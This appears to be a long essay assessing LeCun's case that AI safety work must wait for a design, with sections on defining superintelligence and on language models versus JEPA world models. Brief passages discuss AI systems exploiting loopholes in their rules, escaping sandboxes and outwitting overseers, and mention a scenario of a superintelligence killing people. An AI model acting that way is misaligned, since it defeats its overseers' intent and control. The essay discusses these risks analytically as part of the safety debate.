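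Collingridge's remedy, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was to favour decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Collingridge called this property corrigibility, a word AI researchers now apply to systems that let people correct them. Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that developers cannot tell how much to spend on it unless they have some idea of what may go wrong. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring the air for exhaust fumes. Croy therefore argues that developers need at least rough predictions, and that they can usually make them because few technologies are entirely new.

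The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the dilemma against about forty years of experience and finds it too pessimistic. People can often understand a new technology's dangers before they understand the technology, because the harm comes about in a familiar way. As the article puts it, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." Chemists still know what a factory's fumes will do when its process is new. The Asilomar air locks relied on this kind of knowledge.

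Some dangers from AI are also familiar, such as the theft of a powerful program or an agent with access to systems it should not reach. A machine that pursues its own aims and outwits the people in charge would be a new kind of danger, and the article counts newly identified ways of causing harm among the hardest risks to manage. The successes it cites also depended on the damage being neither sudden nor irreversible, which is why governments could let millions of dirty cars onto the roads and clean them up afterwards.

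### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, gave the best-known version of the argument for waiting. In a February 2015 interview, preserved in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might face the problem in hundreds or even thousands of years, he said, but it was so far off that "I don't know how to productively work on that". He repeated the comparison at a conference a year later, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

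Ng was making two separate points, as some readers noticed at the time in an online discussion, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"). He argued that the danger is remote, and that there is no useful work to do on it yet. The second point would hold even if the danger were closer, and it resembles LeCun's first premise.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered Ng in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that when to start preparing depends on how long preparation takes as well as when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin. He also thought Ng's Mars analogy was wrong. Companies are already spending heavily to build ever more capable AI, so a fairer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars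 without considering what they would breathe there.

The asteroid comparison answers the claim that a distant danger can wait well enough. Muehlhauser made a related point in his 2016 reply to LeCun. He agreed that any catastrophe was probably decades away, and added that worried people like him had been saying so all along, so agreeing on the timing did not settle whether to begin work. The comparison is weaker against Ng's second point. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and engineers know roughly what it would take to deflect it, whereas nobody in 2015 could describe the machine that Ng was supposed to make safe.

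Russell answers that argument elsewhere in the article. He argues that researchers usually build AI to pursue a fixed objective, but people cannot specify what they want completely and correctly. A very capable machine that pursues the wrong objective will therefore do harm, whatever chips or software it uses. If he is right, researchers can look for alternatives to fixed objectives without waiting for a design. His description fits language models less neatly, since engineers shape their behaviour through training and written instructions instead of setting down one complete goal. The problem of incomplete instructions remains, however, as Bengio showed five years later.

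### Bengio's reply

In the 2015 discussion, one participant listed Bengio, LeCun and Ng among the serious researchers who thought the risk was overhyped. Bengio has said that he did not expect anything like ChatGPT for decades. On 9 July 2024, less than two months after Leike's thread, he published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a long essay that drew on many debates, some with his friend LeCun.

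Bengio addresses the argument that nobody should regulate human-level AI yet because it does not exist and nobody can know what it will look like. He replies that the missing piece may be only "some trick on top of current methods". He considers it more important that laws, regulators and treaties take years, perhaps decades, to put in place, and that nobody knows when the technology will arrive. This is Russell's point about lead times, applied to institutions, which need much less technical detail than engineers do. Early rules may aim at the wrong target, so Bengio proposes legislating in broad principles and letting the regulator fill in the details as circumstances change, as the American aviation authority does.

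Bengio also restates Russell's worry for systems that take instructions in ordinary language. Someone gives an AI a goal and describes what it must not do. This causes no problem if the goal is easy to reach within those limits, but if it is hard, a capable system will look for readings of the rules that fit their wording and defeat their purpose, much as a company's lawyers look for loopholes in tax law. Bengio could describe this problem without knowing how anyone would build the system.

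Bengio thinks that when the stakes are this high, people should want very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. LeCun would struggle to meet that standard, since he argues that nobody can say much about the safety of a machine that nobody has designed. But someone can accept the standard and still not know which work is worth doing now, just as doctors can have strong reason to worry about a disease before a useful drug trial is possible.

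### Which safety work needs a design

Much of the dispute about LeCun's first premise comes from treating safety work as a single kind of work. The table sorts some common kinds by how much they depend on the system that people eventually build.

| Safety work | What people need to know first | How far it depends on the design |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, regulators and treaties | Who builds powerful AI and which harms to prevent | Very little |
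| Protecting AI models from theft | That a model is a set of computer files | Very little |
| Closed test environments and off switches | How a program can reach the outside world | Very little |
| Controls built into AI chips | That training takes many advanced chips | Partly |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Which abilities matter and how to bring them out | Partly |
| Scalable oversight of work that people cannot easily check | That people train it by judging what it does | Partly |
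| Studying what happens inside a model | How that type of model stores and uses information | Largely |
| LeCun's hard-wired guardrails | How the system plans and uses its objectives | Almost entirely |

The entries in the middle rely on assumptions about future AI that may prove wrong. Bengio favours chips that would run only approved code, but admits this could fail if someone found a way to train powerful AI with far less computing power. Leike's research on scalable oversight assumes that future AI will learn from human judgements roughly as language models do. If LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, some of that effort may be wasted, as a 1925 study of jet safety would have been. Leike could reply that the research costs little compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable, and may improve today's products anyway.

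The first three entries are much harder for LeCun to dismiss. He blamed the Hugging Face hack on leaky sandboxes, which engineers can fix without knowing how to build a superintelligence. A sandbox that contains today's agents might not contain a far more capable system, but engineers don't have to wait for that system before fixing the known leaks.

### Two kinds of missing design

People who fear catastrophe also base an argument on the lack of a design, but they mean a design for reliable control. Bengio calls it an indisputable fact that nobody knows how to make human-level or superhuman AI behave as its developers intend. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the case for alarm in order to criticise it, and that case includes the claim that nobody knows a procedure for giving a powerful AI system any specific goal. Hubinger admitted in September 2026 that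 this was true of Anthropic.

Both sides can be right that nobody knows how to build or control a superintelligence and still draw opposite conclusions. LeCun is reassured that nobody knows how to build one, because it can't harm anyone until somebody does. Not knowing how to control one offers no such protection, and becomes dangerous as soon as somebody learns how to build it.

LeCun does not expect such a day, because he thinks people will learn to build these systems and to control them at the same time. This is usual in mature engineering, where a designer who can calculate what load a bridge will carry can also calculate what will bring it down. Deep learning has worked differently so far. As Bengio points out, engineers design how a system learns, not its behaviour directly, so they may know every detail of the training method and still not know what the finished system will do. Unlike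 with aircraft, then, having the design may not be enough to control the system, which is a problem for LeCun's first premise.

The machine he wants to build is meant to avoid this through guardrails in its design. If human-level AI comes from such a system, his confidence will look much more reasonable than if it comes from a larger language model. His advice not to build anything unsafe also depends on people recognising the danger in time, and on every developer then holding back. Szilard needed the same restraint from a few dozen physicists, and it ended when one of them decided to publish.

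## What it means to be much smarter than people

LeCun and Leike both wrote as if minds could be ranked, with cats at the bottom, future machines at the top and people in between. But a 2024 language model could draft a contract, which no cat can do, and a cat could cross a crowded shelf without knocking anything over, which few robots could do. Robbins (2026) asks "Smarter at what?" in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice. If nobody can answer that question, LeCun and Leike were not arguing about anything definite.

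### Success in many environments

The best-known mathematical answer comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. From ten definitions by psychologists they distilled one of their own, which says that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be a game, a puzzle or a job. It gives the agent observations and rewards, which are numbers showing how well things are going, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. A single score then combines the agent's results everywhere:

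score = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in one environment, and it never exceeds 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it, while a long random string has a high K. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many. They favoured simple ones to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

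Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score. It plays one fairly complex game superbly but can do nothing else, so a crude program that records which actions brought rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter were not sure that people would score especially well either, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

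Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K in every case. A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, much as the length of a text depends on its language, and nobody has found a neutral choice of machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), whose first author is the Jan Leike of the 2024 thread, proves that this choice can reverse the ranking. It describes machines on which short programs produce worlds that permanently punish any departure from a fixed routine. On such a machine, an agent that does nothing can come very close to the top score. Leike and Hutter called the measure "entirely subjective", but they also considered these machines unnatural, so a sensible choice may still exist.

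*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that results in simple environments determine almost all of the score, even though nearly all environments are complex. A high scorer might therefore be useless at designing a factory. The formula shows that intelligence can be defined consistently as a single number, but that number may not measure what people fear or hope for.

### Beating the experts task by task

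Superintelligence is usually defined by comparison with the best humans. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a set of forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, defines it as being "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". Testers can make this comparison one task at a time, without measuring intelligence as a single number. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a similar scale from Google DeepMind, on which a "Superhuman" system outperforms every skilled person.

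In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues set a milestone called the "Superhuman AI Researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The company would have to consider the whole job to make that choice, including the parts that no test covers.

Some words in these definitions are imprecise. "Virtually all" depends on who writes the list of tasks, and "cognitive" excludes physical work such as mending a boiler. "Much better" also requires a measure of distance, and Brock (2026) objects to this in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. An IQ score ranks a person relative to other people, so someone who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70. Brock compares IQ with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which.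 Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, but diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

Brock's complaint counts against anyone who draws intelligence as a line on a graph and extends it, as he says Sam Altman does in writing of "linearly increasing intelligence". It counts less against comparisons on a single task, because many tasks have their own units. For example, a difference in chess ratings predicts how often one player will beat another.

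LeCun also co-wrote a paper on what these words should mean, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). He and his colleagues argue that human intelligence is not general at all. In their view, people are good at what their ancestors needed for survival and fail to notice what they cannot do. Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of all three and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

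They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method works best on every problem. That rules out a machine that is best at everything conceivable, but superintelligence in the task-based sense only has to beat people at what people do. A company could achieve it with a collection of specialised systems. Instead of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do, and can also do useful things people cannot. This is close to the task-based definition with learning added, so LeCun can hardly object that "smarter than us" is meaningless.

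### Pinker's and Jordan's objections

On 26 September 2026, Pinker responded to a challenge to a public debate with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). He complained that stories of AI catastrophe treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that rises from animals through dull and clever people to AI, and ends in a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He returned to the subject on 23 November in a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). Robbins credits him for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir" in that essay.

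Pinker makes two independent claims. Intelligence might be a single quantity and still be useless without data, or it might be a bundle of separate skills, and a machine could be superhuman at each one.

He is right that intelligence cannot replace knowledge, and even the theorists he might be expected to disagree with accept this. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger offers a player twenty ten-dollar notes, one per round. The player gets each note by saying "yes", but the stranger secretly plans to shoot the player for saying "yes" in the thirteenth round. An intelligent player would keep saying "yes" and die, though a very dim one might say "no" in that round and live. Even AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on their measure of intelligence, has to learn about its environment from experience, and Leike and Hutter showed that it may explore too little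 to correct its first assumptions. Legg and Hutter's definition therefore doesn't require omniscience, and an AI could be far better than people at most tasks without it.

Michael I. Jordan objects to the word "superintelligence". He calls it a "science-fiction term", but he is less dismissive of the idea than that phrase suggests. When his interviewer said he had called it absurd, he answered, "Not absurd", according to Cerf. His complaint goes back to 2019, when he warned in print about the term "artificial intelligence". He thought it would obviously cause hysteria, and he has since watched people move on to "AGI" and then to "superintelligence" as each term stopped being enough. People have certainly been quicker to adopt grander terms than to define them carefully. But whether a machine could beat experts at nearly all tasks doesn't depend on what anyone calls it.

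### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). He says his argument needs only the common-sense observation that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He expects later models to be more intelligent still and at some point to surpass people. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no convincing argument that it must do so at any particular point, such as just below human level.

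He also argues that Pinker has a poor record of prediction. In 2022 they disagreed about whether larger models would stop making elementary mistakes, such as getting 2 + 1 wrong. Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it" in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, and later models did stop making them. Pinker had added that even such progress would not show that the models were approaching AGI, "whatever that is". His failed forecast is a good reason to distrust his judgment of how far deep learning can go, but it doesn't refute his account of what intelligence is.

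Alexander responds to that account by pointing out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, for general intelligence. He notes that Pinker himself has explained this well. He writes that researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates, and have extended the work to birds. Among AI models, the best translators are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in those skills.

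The study Alexander cites on birds and other animals tested only one ability, self-control. The correlation among AI models may come from how companies build them, since a newer model usually has more computing power and data behind it, which would improve many separate skills at once. Still, Alexander's argument depends only on the improvement. If models get better at almost everything together, "smarter" is a fair summary even if no single factor explains the change.

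A correlation among abilities doesn't show how far they can rise. Tall people tend to have long arms, but that doesn't mean a person could grow to ten metres. *g* is also consistent with separate mechanisms because, as Legg and Hutter point out, distinct abilities can still vary together. Pinker's account of how minds work is therefore compatible with Alexander's claim that new models keep getting better in all areas.

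The ceiling on performance differs from task to task. Any careful adult can force a draw at noughts and crosses, so no machine can beat such a player, however clever it is. In chess, the ceiling turned out to be far above Magnus Carlsen's level. Before the exchange he published as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* (Hanania), Richard Hanania had suggested that intelligence may have diminishing returns, with each addition achieving less than the one before. A superintelligence could then be less powerful than its admirers expect, even if it were nowhere near a hard limit. But diminishing returns don't imply that the gains level off near human intelligence, and finding out whether they do requires looking at particular tasks.

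The need for observation does not mean that human intelligence is near the limit either. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. The measurements were publicly available for over fifty years before Einstein explained them with general relativity in 1915. A smarter mind might have found the explanation sooner from the same data, though no mind could have worked out the size of the shift before anyone had observed the planet.

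### Designing a drug

Medicine is a good test of Pinker's point, because it needs both hard thinking and slow experiments. The table separates the two.

| Step | What more intelligence could speed up or improve | What would still have to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what in the body to target | Finding patterns in published research and genetic data | New measurements where none exist |
| Designing a molecule | Proposing and ranking candidates | Making the best ones and testing them |
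| Tests in cells and animals | Choosing fewer and more informative tests | Cells growing and animals reacting |
| Trials in people | Choosing patients, doses and what to measure | The disease running its course and slow side effects appearing |
| Approval | Preparing and checking the evidence | Regulators reaching a decision |

Suppose a drug takes twelve years from first idea to approval, and that scientists spend three of those years thinking and nine waiting for results. The total is realistic, though the split is only illustrative. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would cut the time to nine years, as Pinker's argument predicts. An even smarter AI would not shorten it further if the experiments stayed the same.

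But researchers also rely on thinking to choose which experiments to run. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, often because they don't work well enough in patients. If better predictions raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. Each drug would still take nine years, so patients would wait years for the first ones and then get many more.

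A very capable system might also shorten the wait for trial results. It could find a blood test that predicts within months whether a drug will prevent heart attacks years later, although researchers would first have to check the test against real heart attacks. It could also run more trials at the same time, if enough patients volunteered. Amodei, who is hopeful about AI in medicine, still counts the speed of experiments among the limits on a very intelligent system.

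These limits make some forecasts hard to believe. Pinker opens his November essay with a scenario that Alexander helped write in 2025, in which a superintelligence provides "cures for most diseases" before it kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. An AI that started work in 2027 could not have properly tested most of those cures by then unless trials became much shorter.

Other work involves much less waiting. A mathematician needs no laboratory to prove a theorem, and a programmer can test a change to software thousands of times a day. A machine might therefore be far ahead of people at writing software, or at breaking into it, while only moderately ahead in medicine. Such unevenness is to be expected on Pinker's account of intelligence, but it would not be reassuring if the machine's strongest skills were the ones it needed to get out of a sandbox.

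## Whether language models lead to such systems

Many people in the industry thought they already had a design for a machine smarter than a cat when LeCun wrote that nobody had even a hint of one. Language models had improved for years as companies made them larger and trained them on more text, and the simplest forecast was that this would continue until they matched people. In May 2025, LeCun said that reaching human-level AI just by scaling up language models was "just not going to happen", according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He was still calling them a dead end in July 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He has never called them useless, but he thinks they lack abilities that more text will not supply. Two and a half years of new models have tested that claim.

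### Four missing abilities

In an early 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun said language models lack four abilities, or have them only "in a very primitive way", according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*: understanding the physical world, remembering things for a long time, reasoning and planning. He later said cats have all four.

LeCun begins his argument about the physical world by comparing how much data a language model and a child take in. A language model of that time learned from about 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, or roughly 20 trillion bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read all of it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumes that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second. He estimates that the child has taken in about fifty times as much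 data as the model, nearly all of it before learning to read.

The calculation is weaker than it looks. *Highlights* cites another estimate of how much data the optic nerve carries, which is only a tenth as large, and adds that the useful information is probably far less, since one moment of sight is much like the next. People born blind get none of this data and still learn to reason as well as anyone. LeCun could reply, as he said in the interview, that touch brings in about as much data as sight. But his figures show at most that children have a rich source of knowledge that a text model lacks, not how much of that knowledge a machine could learn from what people have written.

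LeCun had already been wrong once about what language models could learn. In January 2022 he told Fridman that even a very large language model would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. By 2023 models trained only on text were answering such questions correctly.

A 2024 experiment supports him better. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys, as 蒋 (2026) recounts in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese survey of research on world models. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when the researchers asked for detours. It had learned what routes look like without forming a map good enough to find new ones. The model was small and had seen only directions, so the result may not carry over to ChatGPT. The survey also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who complains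 that "world model" has come to mean whatever current AI lacks. If she is right, LeCun's claim is hard to refute, because a critic can always say that a successful system still has no proper world model.

His point about memory is easier to state precisely. Training sets the numbers inside a language model, called its weights, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. The model can use the text it is given during a conversation, but it doesn't store that text in its weights. Developers work around this by having agents save notes in files and look them up later. A cat's brain, by contrast, keeps changing as the cat learns.

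On reasoning, LeCun complains that a language model does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question is. People, by contrast, think longer about harder problems.

Planning means imagining where different actions would lead and choosing among them. LeCun's usual example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. He would first decide to go to the airport and catch a plane, then break the journey to the airport into getting out of his chair, taking the lift and finding a taxi. He would leave the details until he needed them rather than plan every muscle movement in advance. He calls this hierarchical planning, and in 2024 he said nobody knew how to train a machine to find the right levels of detail for itself.

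### The error argument

LeCun also has a mathematical argument that language models must fail at long tasks. A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next token is, picking one, adding it to the text and starting again. Suppose that every token has the same probability *e* of taking the answer outside the range of acceptable ones, that the errors are independent, and that the model can never recover. An answer of *n* tokens is then right with probability

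P = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 37 per cent of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.004 per cent of the time. On these assumptions, a model could write a long proof or a working program only if its error rate were extremely low.

LeCun told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption". He accepted that companies can train a model to answer common questions well, perhaps 80 per cent of what people ask, but thought there were far too many other possible questions for them to cover.

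The independence assumption poorly describes how language models write. Most words in a proof follow almost automatically from the ones before, and the risk lies in a few choices, such as which method to try. The formula also treats every mistake as permanent, although a model can correct a wrong line. The table uses illustrative repair rates to show how much correction matters for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

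| Assumption | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| Every token carries a 1% risk, with no repairs | 0.004% |
| Only ten of the tokens carry that risk | 90% |
| Every token carries it, but the model repairs 95% of its errors | 61% |
| Every token carries it, but the model repairs 99% of its errors | 90% |

A model can also try a problem repeatedly. If one attempt is right 37 per cent of the time, ten independent attempts will include at least one right answer about 99 per cent of the time. This helps only if something can pick out the right answer, as a test often can in software and a proof checker can in mathematics.

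In September 2024, four months after the exchange with Leike, OpenAI released o1, a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on the AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, with one attempt at each, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o, its previous main model. Accuracy rose as the model spent longer reasoning, whereas the formula implies that the extra text should have made its answers worse. The longer reasoning also partly addresses LeCun's complaint about reasoning, because a model that writes more tokens for a hard problem does more computation on it.

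Planning also improved, though less completely. Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati, who had long doubted that language models could plan, gave o1 puzzles about stacking blocks in a required order. It solved 98 per cent of them, while the best earlier language model had solved about 63 per cent. When they replaced the familiar words in the puzzles with misleading ones, o1 still solved 53 per cent, while earlier models had solved less than 5 per cent. On puzzles that needed at least twenty steps, its score fell to about 24 per cent. LeCun was right that longer problems are harder for these models, but the decline here was much steeper than his formula implies. If each step carried the same small, independent risk of error, a model that solved 98 per cent of the ordinary puzzles should still have solved more than 90 per cent of puzzles three or four times as long. Each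 step seems to have been harder to get right in the longer puzzles.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun set out his alternative in a 2022 position paper. In the abstract, which Benzon posted in *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun asks how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals. His central idea is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

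Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text. LeCun says he and his colleagues spent about ten years trying to teach machines about the physical world in a similar way, by training them to predict the next frame of a video, and failed. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but nobody knows a useful way to do the same for every possible next frame. If a camera pans across a room, a viewer can guess that more wall is coming, but not the texture of the carpet. A system that has to predict every pixel wastes resources on unpredictable details. AMI Labs (2026) gives the same reason for building models that ignore whatever they cannot predict.

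A JEPA predicts a summary of the next frame. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe one of the simplest versions, and LeCun is among the co-authors. It works like this:

1. A network called an encoder turns each video frame into a short list of numbers, its representation.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes that list and an action, such as moving a robot arm to the left, and predicts the list for the next frame.
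3. Training compares the prediction with the list that the encoder makes from the real next frame, and adjusts both networks to bring the two closer.
4. An extra term in the training stops the encoder from cheating. Without it, the encoder could give every frame the same list, and the predictions would be perfect and useless. Researchers call this failure collapse.
5. To plan, the system encodes the present view and a picture of the goal. It tries out many random sequences of actions in the predictor, keeps those that end closest to the goal, and searches for better ones nearby.
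6. The robot carries out the first few actions, looks again and makes a new plan.

In symbols, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

loss = ‖predicted list − actual list‖² + λ × collapse penalty

The collapse penalty grows as the lists depart from an even, bell-shaped spread, and λ sets its weight. Because the encoder and the predictor learn together, the encoder tends to keep what helps predict the future and drop the rest. The model has 15 million parameters, very few by current standards, and trains in a few hours on one chip. Maes and colleagues also tested it on videos of physically impossible events, and its prediction errors reliably identified them.

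A JEPA also feeds its own predictions back into itself, and Maes and colleagues write that its errors accumulate as it predicts further ahead. Their remedy is for it to look again before the errors grow too large. A language model does much the same when it runs a program, reads the error message and tries again, so accumulating errors are no reason to prefer one design to the other.

LeCun's case against predicting pixels has also weakened. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that systems that generate pictures have successfully simulated games such as Minecraft. Speed is a better argument for his approach. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, a version built to control robots, takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, which is still slow for a robot. A comparable system that generates pixels takes about four minutes.

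### What the new architecture can do so far

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then trained it on less than 62 hours of robot recordings and used it to control robot arms in two laboratories it had no data from. According to the abstract, reproduced by Language Log, it could pick up objects and put them down when given a picture of the goal. The result was impressive for so little robot data, though the task was simple.

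Newer versions do better. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a JEPA that learns to predict and act at the same time. It succeeded 89.7 per cent of the time in visual planning tests that involve a lot of physical contact, compared with 28.6 per cent for earlier JEPAs. It still failed more than half the time on long tasks, although the success rate there rose from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent.

The most interesting result for LeCun's argument comes from *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which tested hierarchical planning, the ability he said nobody knew how to train. The system stacks several JEPAs so that each level predicts further ahead than the one below. The top level makes a rough plan for reaching the goal, the first step of that plan becomes the target for the next level down, and the lowest level chooses the movements. In tests with a simulated four-legged "ant" in a maze,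 the upper levels kept information about the ant's position and discarded how its legs were bent, without being programmed to do so. A three-level planner reached the goal 73 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a single-level planner, and used less computing.

A fourth level lowered the figure to 63 per cent. In a block-pushing task, three levels were also worse than two, probably because the training clips were too short. LeCun and his colleagues now have a method for one of the problems he listed in 2024, and it works on a simulated ant in a maze. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on recordings of real robots, but only by checking how closely its plans matched what human operators had done. They name control of a physical robot as the next step.

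His group has also tried to show that predicting text is an inefficient way to learn about the world. Other researchers had noticed that as vision models and language models improve, they increasingly represent the same things as similar. Balestriero and LeCun's *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that under idealised conditions, JEPAs trained separately on images and on text will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation. The proof requires them to learn from pairs of observations of the same scene, such as two captions of one photograph. A language model learns from the start of a document and its continuation, which are a much poorer match. Balestriero and LeCun also compared text models by their agreement with an image model. A JEPA with 109 million parameters shared about 18 per cent of its nearest neighbours with the image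 model, compared with about 15 per cent for a language model with 72 billion parameters.

This is good evidence that LeCun's training method needs less data to reach such agreement. But the same evidence shows language models partly reaching it as they grow, which fits badly with calling them a dead end. Agreement with an image model also doesn't establish ability, and the small JEPA can't write a program. The proof doesn't cover JEPAs that predict the results of actions, which LeCun needs for planning. Researchers have also questioned the underlying evidence. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Gröger and colleagues rechecked the apparent agreement between models against a baseline of randomly paired inputs.

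AMI Labs is well funded. IBM reports that it raised $1.03 billion at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, and that World Labs, the company of AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li, has raised another billion for a related approach. In September 2026 AMI Labs was still researching and building, and would not discuss a product or a timetable, according to Begeek's *World models* (2026). That is normal for a young research company, but it means LeCun's alternative has so far been demonstrated mainly in simulations and on simple robot tasks. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) concluded from research by his own circle that the models "stay brittle".

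### The record in mathematics, games and robotics

In October 2024 LeCun told the Wall Street Journal that language models can seem to reason when "they're merely regurgitating information they've already been trained on", as Slashdot quotes him. Unsolved problems in mathematics are a good test of this claim, because their proofs can't be in the training data.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859 and was perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. The AI systems had learned from a vast amount of existing mathematics,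 but human mathematicians also learn from existing work, so if these results count as regurgitation, theirs do too.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing LeCun's four abilities. It is a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, remember what has happened, and plan how to win. When the non-profit ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI models scored under 1 per cent, as LeCun would have expected.

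By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The adapted setup may supply some of the memory or planning that the model itself lacks, but that does not explain how two companies' models went from almost nothing to more than 70 per cent on the standard setup in eight months. Companies may well have trained their models on similar games. Even so, it has become very hard to argue that such systems can't plan in an unfamiliar setting, at least a simple one on a screen.

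Robotics has moved more slowly. Triggs (2026), in *What if the next AI breakthrough isn't a better chatbot?*, observes that AI can be very capable inside a computer but still struggle to act reliably in the physical world. LeCun made the same contrast to Fridman in 2024, saying that language models could pass the bar exam but no machine could learn to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can, or clear a table and fill a dishwasher after being shown once, as a ten-year-old can. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but LeCun's complaint was about how quickly machines learn, and the taxis needed far more practice than any teenager.

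Language models have been of some help in robotics. In 2023 Google DeepMind took a model trained on text and images from the web and trained it further to output robot movements as if they were words. It succeeded 62 per cent of the time in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32 per cent for the company's previous system. Knowledge from the web evidently carries over to the physical world to some degree, but not well enough to produce a robot that can do a family's dishes unsupervised. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes a wider group of computer scientists who have turned to world models because of the limits they see in language models.

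### LeCun's exception for mathematics and software

LeCun has adjusted his view to make an exception for mathematics and software development, which he had not done two years earlier. Speaking in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that in other fields, present AI only replays the knowledge humanity has built up (박 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean news report).

It makes sense to single out those two fields because a computer can check a proof or test a program in seconds. Companies can therefore let a model attempt millions of problems and reward it for each success, and the model can learn methods that nobody wrote down for it. There is no such test for a historian's argument or a business plan. On this reading, LeCun can admit the successes and still expect much slower progress everywhere else.

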